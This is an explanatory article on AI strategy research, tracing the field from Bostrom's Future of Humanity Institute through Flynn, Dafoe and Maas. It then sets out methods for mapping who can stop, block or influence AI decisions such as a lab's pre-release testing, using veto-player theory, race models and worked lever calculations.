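# AI strategy: working out who decides about AI, what moves them and what they can do

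## What AI strategy is and where it came from

AI strategy is the study of the people and organisations whose decisions shape advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers try to establish how much power each of them has, what each wants and knows, what limits them, and which actions they could take under which conditions. A typical question is who could stop a large training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce a new AI model) next month, and whether they would. To find out who could stop it, a researcher reads statutes, contracts and company charters, and learns who has physical control of the machines. To judge whether those people would, the researcher considers what they stand to lose, what they believe about the model and how they have behaved in similar situations. Often the people who want to stop a run are not the people who can. For example, a campaigner with no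 power over a run may want it halted immediately, while the chief executive, who can usually halt it with one instruction, has strong reasons not to.

The phrase "AI strategy" has two more common meanings. In business, it means a company's plan for using AI, such as an insurer's plan to automate its claims handling. Governments also publish national AI strategies, which set out plans for research money, skills and industry. China's, from July 2017, is an early and much-studied example. For a researcher in AI strategy, either kind of document is evidence of what one company or ministry was willing to announce, which may be quite different from what it will fund or enforce.

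### Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute

The field grew out of philosophy. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, published a paper on scenarios for human extinction in 2002 and another, *What is a singleton?*, in 2005. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making body at the top, so the concept already concerns whether one body or many would hold power after some great technological change. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that Bostrom founded in 2005, lists both papers among its key works.

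Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives the fullest history of the institute, though he warns that an insider's account will be neither unbiased nor complete. In his telling, the institute began with a three-year grant and three salaried researchers besides the director, and much of its early work concerned the ethics of human enhancement, partly because funders would pay for it. AI became central later, almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss), and the chapter on AI grew into a research project and then a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). Meanwhile the institute hired two technical AI safety researchers, one in 2011 and one in 2012. In January 2011 it held its first conference devoted to AI, where attendees received an early manuscript of the book. One of the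 speakers was Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded company DeepMind. DeepMind became a leading AI company, and people in his audience went on to study such companies.

The strategic questions of those years concerned generic actors. *Superintelligence* has chapters on "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world, and on "multipolar" outcomes, in which several powers coexist. *Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 paper from the institute, modelled teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can gain speed by skimping on safety. The model left out nationality, shareholders and legal departments. This simplification was reasonable when hardly anyone was building such systems, and it made it possible to study how competition alone might raise the danger, but the model could not be used to predict what a particular company would do.

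### Flynn and the disentanglement bottleneck

*Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017) defines AI strategy research as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to a world with advanced ...", which is now one of the field's standard definitions. Carrick Flynn, who recruited for the institute and managed its AI strategy programme, wrote the piece as career advice in September 2017. He included politics, economics, military affairs, governance and ethics in the field, and credited the definition's wording largely to Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The definition is very broad, and the word "best" makes the field partly a study of what ought to happen.

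Flynn's main claim was that the field was bottlenecked on "disentanglement research", a term he made up for the post and called "squishy". It means turning a confused question into several clear ones that an economist or a lawyer could then take up. He thought this had to come first because the important questions were tangled together and badly defined, and no existing discipline had methods for them. These questions were whether one power or several would end up with advanced AI, how arms races start and how to calm them, and how openly researchers should publish. He considered the skill of disentangling such questions rare and hard to spot in advance, except in people who had already done it well, and he named Bostrom as the model.

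Ben Garfinkel, a colleague, supplied an example for the post, the question of which AI development scenarios are plausible and how their policy implications differ. AI might improve steadily, as industrial machinery did, or jump within a short time from roughly present-day ability to far beyond the human level. With a good classification of such scenarios, researchers could at least say that a given policy helps in two of them and does nothing in a third. Garfinkel thought the field could not yet do this.

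Flynn concluded from this bottleneck that most concrete policy work should wait until the big questions were resolved, and this is the part of his argument that has aged worst. Nobody knew whether there should be a national AI laboratory, strict liability for AI accidents, or tighter or looser intellectual property law for machine learning. A wrong early move would also be hard to undo, since legislators seldom pass the opposite of a law at the request of the same people who recently lobbied for it. Flynn saw only three recommendations as safe to make to governments: fund safety research, commit to the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added joint research projects between governments on neutral ground. Miles Brundage, a reviewer, doubted that even this much detail would hold up. He pointed out that new international projects might leak information, and that governments could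 instead subsidise existing developers that opened themselves to inspection.

Some of Flynn's reviewers questioned whether disentanglement was so central, because they thought many well-defined questions remained unanswered. A commenter under the post raised the more damaging objection that delay also has consequences. If careful people decline to recommend anything, the commenter argued, less careful people will do so and gain standing for having been early. The commenter noted that China had just published its national plan and that other governments would react to it.

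Events since then have supported the commenter's view. Governments wrote rules for AI without waiting for anyone to settle whether its future was unipolar or multipolar. The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", and it is more useful as a record of how the field saw itself in 2017 than as advice. Its idea of disentanglement has held up better than its recommendation to wait. Asking who could stop a training run, and then separately whether they would, is a small example of disentanglement.

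### Dafoe's agenda

An endnote to Flynn's post quotes an unpublished draft in which Dafoe divided AI strategy into four clusters: the technical landscape, AI politics, AI governance and AI policy. He compared the task to building a new city. Work on the technical landscape corresponds to studying inputs and constraints, such as the price and strength of steel. Politics covers the competing motives of developers, residents and businesses, and how they might harm one another or cooperate. Governance means working out the infrastructure, laws and norms of the best possible city and setting them out in a master plan. Policy means drafting the measures that get the city built.

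*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), the published version, appeared in August 2018. It kept the city metaphor but reduced the clusters to three: technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance. It dropped the policy cluster, though the chapter on the technical landscape still mentions it once. The field's name had changed too. Dafoe defined "AI governance" in nearly the same words Flynn had used a year earlier for "AI strategy research", and the newer label is the one that spread.

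The technical cluster covers what advanced AI systems could do, when particular abilities might arrive, and how progress depends on inputs such as computing power, talent, data and time. It also covers whether outsiders can tell if a system is safe without intruding on its developer, which matters a great deal for any agreement between rivals. Dafoe placed relations among firms, governments, researchers and publics under AI politics. This cluster includes the questions of when these groups would become alarmed, and what event might do for AI what the Soviet satellite Sputnik did for the space race. It also includes when a state would take control of AI research or close it to foreigners, what starts a race between countries, and how they could get out of one. The ideal governance cluster covers the institutions people would build if they could cooperate, and the values those institutions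 should serve.

AI strategy in the narrower sense, research on who shapes advanced AI and what moves them, sits mostly in Dafoe's politics cluster. It also draws on his technical cluster, because judging what AI developers can do requires some knowledge of the technology. It largely leaves the question of what ideal governance would look like to others, although people in the field disagree about how far research on AI politics can be separated from that question. Dafoe's later handbook chapter, *AI Governance*, gives the word "governance" both a descriptive and a normative meaning.

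The field never settled on its terminology. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected the competing definitions in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023). In one, AI strategy is the study of "big picture AI policy questions"; in another, it is research that informs interventions "to make AI go better". A related term, AI macrostrategy, covers the question of where the next unit of money or effort would do most good. Readers of the older literature have to check which of these an author means.

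To motivate his agenda, Dafoe asked readers to imagine that, a year later, a leading AI lab comes to believe that a big push would bring superhuman abilities in strategically important domains within 6 to 24 months. These might include cyber-operations, persuasion and AI research itself. He asked what the lab should do and what advice governments should get. This was a good prompt in 2018, but it doesn't specify a lab, so readers can't ask who sits on its board, which country's courts have jurisdiction over it or whose chips it rents. The answers would decide much of what happened next.

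### From unnamed labs to named ones

The field that took up Dafoe's agenda was tiny. Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, guessed that about 60 people were working on AI governance out of concern for its very long-term effects. He ordered their work from general to applied: strategy research to identify goals worth pursuing, tactics research to find plans for achieving them, then policy drafting, advocacy and implementation. Most of his examples of strategy research were abstract, such as forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, but he also included a Washington research centre's map of the semiconductor supply chain. Such a map lists specific companies and their locations, so it bears directly on who can cut off whose supplies.

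By the end of 2023, such lists had become a normal part of the field. Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI governance*, sorted the literature into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options and work that recommends policies. Work that identifies options maps the key actors, their levers (the actions open to them that could change an outcome) and the pathways by which other people might influence them. The 2013 race model had interchangeable teams, whereas Maas listed OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, the Dutch company ASML that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, the German firm that supplies ASML's lenses, and individual British ministries. He estimated that his review captured at most 70% of the relevant work, partly because so much of it circulated only in unpublished drafts.

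Companies and governments had forced the change by acting. When Maas finished his review, President Biden had recently signed an executive order on AI and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Months earlier, *Fundamental Challenges in AI Governance* had reported that, as of September 2023, no country had comprehensive AI legislation and governments had mostly produced declarations, strategy documents and draft laws. The EU's act became law in 2024. Once a law exists, someone has to enforce it by a set date and on a set budget, and companies have to decide whether to comply, lobby or sue. Dafoe's question about when a state would take control of AI research becomes a question of which official could do so, under which law, and whether a judge would allow it.

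This makes the work easier to check, because a claim that a given governor will sign a given bill turns out right or wrong by a known date, while a general claim about how competing teams behave is hard to refute. But the facts go out of date. Maas's list of leading companies includes Inflection and Adept, which lost their leaders and many of their staff in 2024 to Microsoft and Amazon respectively. It omits DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose models startled American investors in early 2025, though it leaves a space for frontier labs not yet known.

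The Future of Humanity Institute, where much of this work started, closed on 16 April 2024. By the institute's account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and declined to renew the remaining contracts in late 2023. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an outside account by Ough, calls it one of the "quirkiest and most ambitious" academic institutes. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* reports that the Centre for the Governance of AI, from which Dafoe had published his agenda, had become independent. In its closing statement, the institute said that AI companies and government agencies now pursued topics that had once struggled for a place in a single philosophy department. This description is flattering to the institute but accurate about where the work went. As a result of that shift, some of the people who study the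 main actors now work for them.

### Compute, training runs and safety frameworks

Three terms come up in almost every question about who controls advanced AI.

Compute is the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI models. Researchers usually measure training compute as the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. One definition in Maas's collection sets the threshold for a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most capable general models, at 10²⁶ operations. Another sets it at 2 × 10²⁴, one-fiftieth as many, so the choice of definition greatly affects how many companies are above the threshold.

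A training run is the process that uses this compute. Engineers start with a network of billions or more adjustable numbers, feed it data, measure how far its output is from the target, and have the chips adjust the numbers slightly to shrink the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Only a few organisations can do this at the frontier because it takes so many chips. Suppose that one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a round figure for illustration. It would need about 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, while fifty thousand such chips would need 58 days. A run on that scale therefore occupies a very large data centre for around two months. Outsiders can find such a place, and because it has an owner and needs a power supply, several parties have some influence over it. A lab that halts a run loses time and pays for idle chips, but it keeps the model and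 can generally resume from the last copy of the numbers, which engineers save as they go.

In a published safety framework, a lab sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, what results would cross a threshold, and what it will then do, such as tighten security, limit who may use the model, or hold back its release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are well-known examples. These thresholds are based on the dangerous abilities themselves, while a compute threshold is only a proxy for them. Their weakness, which Maas notes in discussing similar definitions, is that someone has to design tests that reliably detect the ability, whereas counting operations is comparatively simple. The lab can also rewrite its framework unless a law or contract binds it to what it published. A framework is useful to a strategist mainly because it records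 in advance what the company claims it would do, so anyone can later compare that with what the company did.

### The main actors in late 2026

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general models. In the United States and Britain these are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; in China they include DeepSeek and Alibaba. A lab's management has the most direct control over a training run, but Maas lists employees as actors in their own right. Few people know how to run training at this scale, and rivals will readily hire them. A lab that lost a large share of them at once would struggle to finish the training it had started.

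Labs depend on suppliers and investors. Nvidia designs most of the chips they use, though Google designs its own. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced designs of both, using ASML's machines. These firms strongly influence how much compute will exist in two years, but they have little influence over a training run that starts next month on chips already installed. Cloud providers, above all Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own many of the data centres that house the chips. A provider could in principle cut off a customer's training run within hours, but this would probably break a contract and might damage the provider's own investment, since Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. Labs also need other investors because they spend more than they earn from customers. These investors have the most influence while a lab is raising money.

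On the government side, legislatures such as the US Congress, the California Legislature and the European Parliament write the laws, and rarely finish one within a month. Executives, meaning presidents, governors, ministers and their departments, can move much faster because existing law already lets them buy AI systems, license exports and invoke emergency statutes. Regulators, such as the European Commission's AI Office and the US Federal Trade Commission, apply the rules to particular companies. Courts can stop a company or a government in days by issuing an injunction, but only after somebody with standing sues.

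The public has the least control over any single decision about AI. Voters choose legislators, customers can switch chatbots, and residents can fight a data centre near their homes. These actions wouldn't stop a training run next month, but they may well affect whether an official who could stop it thinks doing so is worth the trouble.

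## How to map actors, incentives, limits and levers

To turn a list of actors into a forecast, a researcher picks a single decision and a date, then finds out who can make that decision, who can block it and who can get round the people who block it. The researcher then works out those people's incentives, what constrains them and what they know. For each action open to them, the researcher asks what has to be true before they can take it, what they would have to give up, how long it would take, whether they could undo it and how others would respond. The result is a set of conditional forecasts, each giving the probability that an actor will do something if named conditions hold.

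### Maas's actors, levers and pathways

Maas supplies most of the terms for this work. He defines a key actor as one whose decisions significantly affect how advanced AI turns out, either directly or by strongly affecting other key actors' decisions. A chief executive who orders a release affects the outcome directly, while an investor who will fund only an early release affects it through the chief executive. Maas defines a key decision as a choice to use levers in a way that directly affects the outcome and is hard to reverse. Raising a chatbot's price doesn't fit this definition, since the company can lower it again, but publishing a model's weights (the numbers set by training) does, because nobody can recall the copies.

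Maas writes that a lever can act on the outcome itself, on the conditions around it or on another key actor's choice. For example, a lab can test its models, set up an internal audit team, give its board authority to pause research, or restrict by contract what customers do. Chip makers could build performance limits or a remote shutdown into their hardware. Legislatures can require licences, ban a practice, or change the law on liability, copyright or competition. He adds that the American government can use the Defense Production Act (a statute that lets the president direct private industry), vet visa applicants, issue secrecy orders, and nationalise companies or their computers.

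People who hold no lever may still have a pathway to influence, meaning a way to affect whether and how someone else uses one. In one of Maas's examples, employees put their worries about a product in writing, which makes the company more cautious because a court is more likely to hold it liable for a danger its own staff had described. He also lists training courses for judges, new legal analogies, jobs close to ministers, and films, citing a *Mission: Impossible* instalment that deepened President Biden's concerns about AI before he signed his 2023 executive order.

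The same body can have a lever over one decision and only a pathway to another. A regulator has a lever if it can order a lab to submit to a test, but only a pathway if it can just advise legislators to require one. Maas's lists don't show which of the two an actor has in a particular case, and he doesn't claim that they do. He warns that the importance of each actor differs hugely between worldviews. He also lists some levers for which he found no literature, so a statutory power with an office and a budget can appear next to an idea that nobody has tried.

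### Starting from actors or from decisions

*Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), a post for the research group AI Impacts, arranges this analysis as a sequence of steps. A researcher identifies actors whom someone might be able to affect, lists the actions open to them, judges which of those would be good, considers what the actors stand to gain or lose, and looks for ways to improve their choices. Judging which actions would be good depends on the researcher's values, and a researcher who wants to predict what will happen has to keep that judgement from influencing the answers about options and incentives.

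For the first step, Stein-Perlman listed what states can do and what labs can do, because he had not seen any lists like these. States can regulate, seize property and nationalise companies, fund research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, build up military and cyber capabilities, and support or attack people, companies and other states. They can also share information, make treaties and set norms. Labs can deploy a system or hold it back, and publish research or keep it private. They can merge, coordinate with rivals to avoid risky systems, open themselves to an auditor, or commit to stop and help a competitor. Less obvious entries include demonstrating a danger to change what other labs believe, and capturing scarce resources such as the language data that a lab's users produce.

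He acknowledged that these lists miss inventive actions, because they record only what actors already do. To find such actions, he recommended studying how an actor thinks and looking for its blind spots. He used "affordances" to mean possible actions that an actor would take if someone suggested them.

Stein-Perlman also mentioned that one can begin with decisions, choosing those that seem important and open to influence. A researcher who starts from actors may end up with a catalogue dominated by the best-known companies, whether or not they matter to anything in dispute. Starting from a decision shortens the catalogue quickly, but the researcher then inherits somebody else's framing of the options. For example, someone who asks only whether a governor will sign a bill will not notice that a cloud provider could write the same requirement into its contracts. For forecasting, the decision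 is the better place to start, because only a forecast about a specific decision can turn out wrong. Going through the lists of actors afterwards helps to catch options that the framing left out.

### Fixing the decision and opening up the organisations

Suppose a large American lab expects to release its next flagship model in about a year, and several people want an outside team to test it for dangerous abilities first. The lab has a voluntary policy on such tests, and a state legislature is considering a bill that would let a regulator require them. The lab and the bill are invented, but this kind of situation is ordinary.

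The researcher has to word the question so that two people who disagree about AI would still agree on the answer. "Will the lab be responsible?" fails this test. "Will an outside team test the model before the lab releases it to the public, with release by 31 December 2027?" comes closer. It still needs rules for how much access the team must have and what counts as an outside team, since a lab may pay or choose its testers. It also needs a rule for what happens if the lab misses the date, and the simplest is that the question lapses.

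Next, the researcher lists the actors and divides each organisation into its parts. An AI lab, for example, has a board that can dismiss the chief executive, a chief executive who sets the release date, a safety team that writes the risk report, and a sales team that has promised the model to customers. These people may want different things, and only some of them can act on what they want. Maas's list of actors in and around a company also includes shareholders, activist employees, corporate partners, competitors, industry groups and the press. In government, the legislature has two chambers, each with committees, and the regulator has an appointed head and lawyers who will have to defend its orders in court.

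Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) work with much larger units. In *The Digital Gorilla*, they divide society into four actors: People, the State, Enterprises and certain advanced AI systems. They trace how five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) flow between them. They include AI because such systems already screen job applicants, decide who gets a loan and curate information with little human involvement. They say this is a claim about function and doesn't depend on whether an AI system is conscious or a person.

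The scheme suits its purpose of designing checks and balances for liberal democracies, but it is too coarse for predicting one decision. In the example, the State includes a legislature that may pass the bill, a governor who may veto it and a court that may suspend it, and the forecast depends on how those three differ. Enterprises covers both the lab and the cloud provider that could refuse to host its model. Listing an AI system as an actor makes little difference here, because somebody at the lab still has to approve the release, even if a model drafted the risk report. That person's reliance on the model belongs under information. The five kinds of power are more useful for checking whether a list of actors has left out those without legal authority. For example, a researcher who reads only statutes will miss the narrative power of a newspaper that shapes how legislators understand the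 last accident.

### Who can act, who can block and who can go round them

For each person on the list, the researcher asks separately what that person can do alone and what they can stop. Political scientists have studied the second question in detail. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required to change the status quo. A collective actor, such as a chamber of parliament, agrees by majority vote. Presidents and chambers are institutional veto players, while the parties in a governing coalition are partisan veto players because each can block a bill by withholding its votes.

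An example with invented numbers shows how vetoes combine. Existing law requires labs to give a regulator 30 days' notice before a release. One chamber of the legislature would like 60 days, the other 50, and the governor 20. If each prefers whichever number is closer to its own ideal, the first chamber will prefer anything between 30 and 90 days to the present law, the second anything between 30 and 70, and the governor anything between 10 and 30. No number improves on the present law for all three, so the law stays as it is. A new governor whose ideal is 40 days would accept any increase up to 50, and the chambers could then get most of what they want.

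Tsebelis's general result is that change becomes harder as the number of veto players rises, as their positions move apart, and as each collective player becomes more united. Unity matters because a divided chamber offers more ways to put together a majority for something new. *Veto Players*, his later book, adds that judges and bureaucrats gain independence where policy is hard to change. A legislature that can't agree on a new statute can't easily overrule an official who reads an old one broadly. A researcher who finds a deadlocked legislature should therefore look next at the agencies and courts.

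A researcher can use the theory to identify who can block a decision, but predicting whether they will requires knowing what they want. In a review of this literature, Ganghof (2003) described its common premise that players with a veto will use it to further their interests. The studies he reviewed either assume those interests or try to measure them. In AI cases, a researcher often has to assume them and should say so.

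The concept of a veto player also needs care when carried over from parliaments to labs, because a veto preserves the status quo, and for AI the status quo is often that development continues. A legislator who can block any new law can keep a training run legal but can't halt it. To find out who could stop something, one has to know what happens if nobody acts. A safety team is a veto player if the lab's rules require its sign-off before a model ships. If the model instead ships on 1 March unless the chief executive intervenes, the team can only advise, however senior its members are.

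Finally, the researcher checks whether somebody can replace or bypass each person or organization that can act or block action. A safety chief whom the chief executive can dismiss has a weaker veto than one who answers to the board. A governor's veto stops a bill only if the legislature lacks the votes to override it, usually two-thirds of each chamber. A cloud provider that refuses to host a model loses its leverage if a competitor has spare chips, but moving a large system takes time, and the delay may decide the outcome when there is a fixed deadline. A board can formally dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon, but it has to consider who else would leave.

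### Incentives and constraints

An incentive is what an actor expects to gain or lose from a choice. In the example, the chief executive may expect revenue from an early release and may fear a scandal if the model helps somebody commit a crime. A regulator in its first year may want a visible success, or may care most about not losing its first court case. There is some evidence that job titles are an unreliable guide to such motives, though researchers are tempted to rely on them.

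For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) sent personalised questionnaires to twelve decision makers in North America and Europe, and published the answers as portraits of fictional characters. An executive at a large international technology company reported making some choices for the social good, while an academic weighed projects by their cost-effectiveness. A senator says he can't do without the help of interest groups. He asks each group who disagrees with it and why, and if he later finds a major objection that the group left out, he discounts its views at once. A group that wants to influence him therefore has to tell him about the major objections to its position, a condition that no statute or organisation chart would have revealed.

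The study has obvious limits, most of which Mackenzie and colleagues acknowledge. Twelve people are too few to generalise from, and they were describing themselves. One public servant declined most questions for fear of being identified, but did say that the general public could get in touch. The study also uses "levers of power" more broadly than Maas uses "lever". Its thirteen levers include norms, labels, regulators and conferences, so some are actors and others are features of the setting. Mackenzie and colleagues rate regulators as "lacking in purview" and norms as "in flux; accessible". They also offer five untested hypotheses, including that informal methods are gaining ground because formal ones can't keep up. The individual answers are more useful to a strategist than the ratings. They show what a short questionnaire can add if the researcher also compares what people say with how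 they have voted, spent or signed before.

Constraints narrow the choices that incentives would otherwise favour. A law may forbid an action, a contract may penalise it, or the actor may lack the money, staff or time. The lab in the example may have agreed to deliver the model to a large customer by a certain day, and the outside testers may have enough people for only one model at a time. Constraints are usually easier to document than incentives because they leave written records, and a researcher can often rule out half of an actor's apparent options before having to guess at motives. Constraints that an actor can pay to remove are more difficult to assess, because a ten-million-dollar penalty that stops a small company is a minor expense for a large one.

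### How information changes behaviour

Two actors with the same powers and motives may behave differently because they know different things. A lab's safety team may see a worrying test result weeks before the board does. A regulator can't demand a test of a model whose existence the lab has kept secret. The researcher therefore notes what each actor will know by the date of the decision and what it believes about the others.

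*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known attempt to work out the effect of such knowledge. It models a race in which each team has a random capability c, with every value from 0 to a maximum μ equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

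The model predicts a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing its choice alone. If two teams know nothing about either team's capability and both choose safety level s, each has an even chance of winning. If one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/2. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(2e). With e = 1 and μ = 1.5, both teams choose a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%.

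If each team instead learns only its own capability, a weak team knows that it is probably behind and gambles on low safety. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk doubles to 50%. If both teams can see both capabilities, the runner-up might try to overtake the leader by choosing lower safety. At e = 1 it will do so whenever it could win with any safety left, so the leader cuts its own safety to match the size of its lead. A lead of 0.4, for example, means a safety level of 0.4. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is about 52%.

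According to the paper's abstract, the danger grows as the teams know more, but the formulas support a narrower claim. In this model, knowing nothing is always at least as safe as knowing something, but knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With e and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 50% when the teams know nothing, 78% when each knows only its own capability and 67% when everything is public. Other changes can matter more than information. At e = 1 and μ = 1.5, raising the number of uninformed teams from two to five raises the risk from 25% to 70%. With two uninformed teams, lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 eliminates the risk because both choose full safety.

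None of these percentages applies to a real company. Nobody can measure μ or e, and in the model the teams move only once and no government, employee or customer can interfere. The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down, although a lab that releases a faulty product may lose ground. Later work gives another reason to be careful about the direction of the effect. In a two-firm game by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Some experimental evidence suggests that a team's place in the race matters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance after each further round that the game would end. It found that falling behind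 drove the unsafe choices, which can happen only if players can see the state of the race.

In the lab example, the model gives a researcher reason to ask who will read the outside team's results, a question they might otherwise skip. If the testers publish the results, rivals learn how capable the lab's new model is, and a rival that sees itself slightly behind may shorten its own testing. A confidential report to the regulator avoids this, but it leaves customers and legislators unable to judge the release.

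### Testing each lever

By this stage the researcher has a short list of actions that somebody could take and might want to take, and each needs the same examination. The bill in the example requires votes in two chambers, a signature, and a regulator with staff who can read a test report. It delays the lab by weeks and uses up some of the favours its sponsors can call in. It takes most of a year to come into force, and repealing it would be as hard as passing it. The lab can respond by suing, by releasing the model before the law takes effect, or by arguing that the model is only an update of an old one and falls outside the definition.

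The lab's voluntary policy has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is already in force, so management can apply it immediately, and it costs little. But management can also rewrite it at any time, and a rival's early release would give them a reason to. A cloud provider's threat to withdraw its machines would work fastest, but the provider has a contract and often an investment to protect, so it probably won't make that threat over a test.

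Whether a lever works can depend on who uses it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the role that each of twenty mechanisms for governing AI at inference, when a trained model is answering requests, could play in four settings. In domestic regulation, one government makes binding rules. In multilateral agreements, several governments coordinate. In self-regulation, AI providers make voluntary commitments, and in marketplace governance, cloud platforms set conditions for every model and customer they serve. A mechanism is a lever if it is central to what the actors in that setting can do, and supporting if it adds a further layer of protection. It is irrelevant if those actors can't put it to regulatory use, and blocked if the setting conflicts with something the mechanism requires.

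| Setting | Lever | Supporting | Irrelevant | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Multilateral agreement | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Self-regulation | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Marketplace governance | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

No mechanism is a lever in all four settings, and six are levers in none. An off-switch for a running model is a lever for a government, which can require it, and for a cloud platform, which can operate it. In a treaty it is only supporting, because the signatories don't run the machines. The three blocked entries are forms of technical proof about what a model or its hardware has done. They are blocked under self-regulation, where an industry sets and polices its own standards, because there is no independent body to check the proof. The only lever under self-regulation is access to a model's written reasoning, which companies can agree to expose without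 a law.

Ansari concludes that whether anyone has built the mechanism limits actors in every setting more than the structure of the setting does. His matrix only partly supports this. Two mechanisms that no vendor offers are irrelevant everywhere. But rules on what AI agents may do are irrelevant to a treaty even though companies already use them, and a voluntary consortium can't enforce national boundaries however good the software is. As he acknowledges, the blocked ratings also depend on his defining self-regulation to exclude independent auditors. The ratings describe what an actor could operate as of May 2026, not whether it would want to, so they help establish the preconditions of a forecast but help little with the rest of it.

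### Comparing levers with numbers

A simple formula combines the separate judgements:

contribution = P(conditions hold) × P(actor uses the lever, given that they hold) × [P(outcome if used) − P(outcome if not used)]

The first factor covers the preconditions, and the second covers incentives, constraints and information. The third is the difference between what happens if the lever is used and what would have happened anyway. It should also account for counter-moves.

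In the example, the outcome is an outside team testing the model before release. Suppose the bill has a 0.3 chance of becoming law and taking effect in time. If it does, there is a 0.5 chance that the regulator demands a test, which would raise the probability of a test from 0.3 to 0.9. The bill adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09, or nine percentage points, to the probability of a test. The voluntary policy has a 0.9 chance of still being in force, and if it is, there is a 0.8 chance that management follows it. But following it only means considering outside testing, which raises the probability of a test from 0.3 to 0.4. The policy adds 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072.

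The law comes out ahead even though it will probably never be used. But if the bill's chance of being in force falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the law's contribution drops to 0.06 and the voluntary policy moves ahead. The two are level at 0.24. Hardly anyone can tell a 0.24 chance of passage from a 0.3 chance a year in advance, so an honest researcher would report that the two levers are about equally useful and that which one is better depends mainly on the bill's prospects.

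The contributions don't simply add up either. If a demand from the regulator decides whether the lab runs the test, regardless of the lab's policy, the policy matters only in the 85% of cases without a demand. If the two levers are independent, together they raise the probability of a test by about 15 percentage points, slightly less than the 16 that addition would give. But independence is doubtful, because a lab that expects the law may let its voluntary policy lapse, or may strengthen it in the hope of persuading legislators that a law is unnecessary.

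The same arithmetic helps to place the pathways in Maas's scheme, because someone without a lever can still change one of the factors. A campaign that raises the bill's chances from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 3 percentage points. Better funding for the regulator adds 1.8 if it raises the chance of a demand from 0.5 to 0.6. Persuading the lab to reword its policy, so that following it raises the probability of a test by 0.2 instead of the current 0.1, adds 7.2. Changes of equal size aren't equally easy to achieve, and the lab may have chosen the vague wording on purpose. Still, the calculation draws attention to the policy's wording, which a campaigner focused on the bill could easily overlook.

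### Writing the conditional forecasts

The second factor in the formula is already a conditional forecast. It could be written as "If the law is in force by 1 July 2027, there is a 50% chance that the regulator will demand an outside test before the release." It includes an actor, an action, a condition and a probability, and outsiders can observe the condition and the action. If the law isn't in force by that date, the forecast lapses and doesn't count toward its author's record. The third factor is also a conditional forecast. If the regulator makes the demand, there is a 90% chance that the test takes place before release. The remaining 10% covers a successful lawsuit or a release that comes too early for the order to apply.

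Some forecasts are more informative when split into conditional estimates. The researcher might put the 80% chance that management follows its voluntary policy at 95% if no rival has released a comparable model by then and at 65% if one has. If a rival's release is as likely as not, the average is still 80%, but the researcher now knows in advance which event to watch for and how much it should change the estimate.

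Stein-Perlman described the ideal product of strategy research as a playbook with a plan for each state of the world we might observe. Conditional forecasts supply the descriptive half of a playbook, and they make a map easier to maintain. If the bill dies in committee in April, the researcher sets the law's first factor to zero and turns to the forecasts about the lab's own policy. Those forecasts still hold unless the bill's failure has changed management's incentive to follow that policy.

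## Describing what actors will do and judging what they should do

Someone can think there is a 50% chance that a regulator will demand a test without having a view on whether it should. People who write about AI often confuse such predictions with judgments, and a board's power to stop a training run is a convenient example for showing the difference.

### One board, three claims

Suppose that a lab has seven directors, that its charter lets any four of them order management to halt a training run, and that the founder appoints four. A descriptive claim would be that the board can stop the run but probably won't. An instrumental claim would be that anyone who wants the board to be readier to stop a run should change who appoints the directors. A normative claim would be that the board ought to stop the run.

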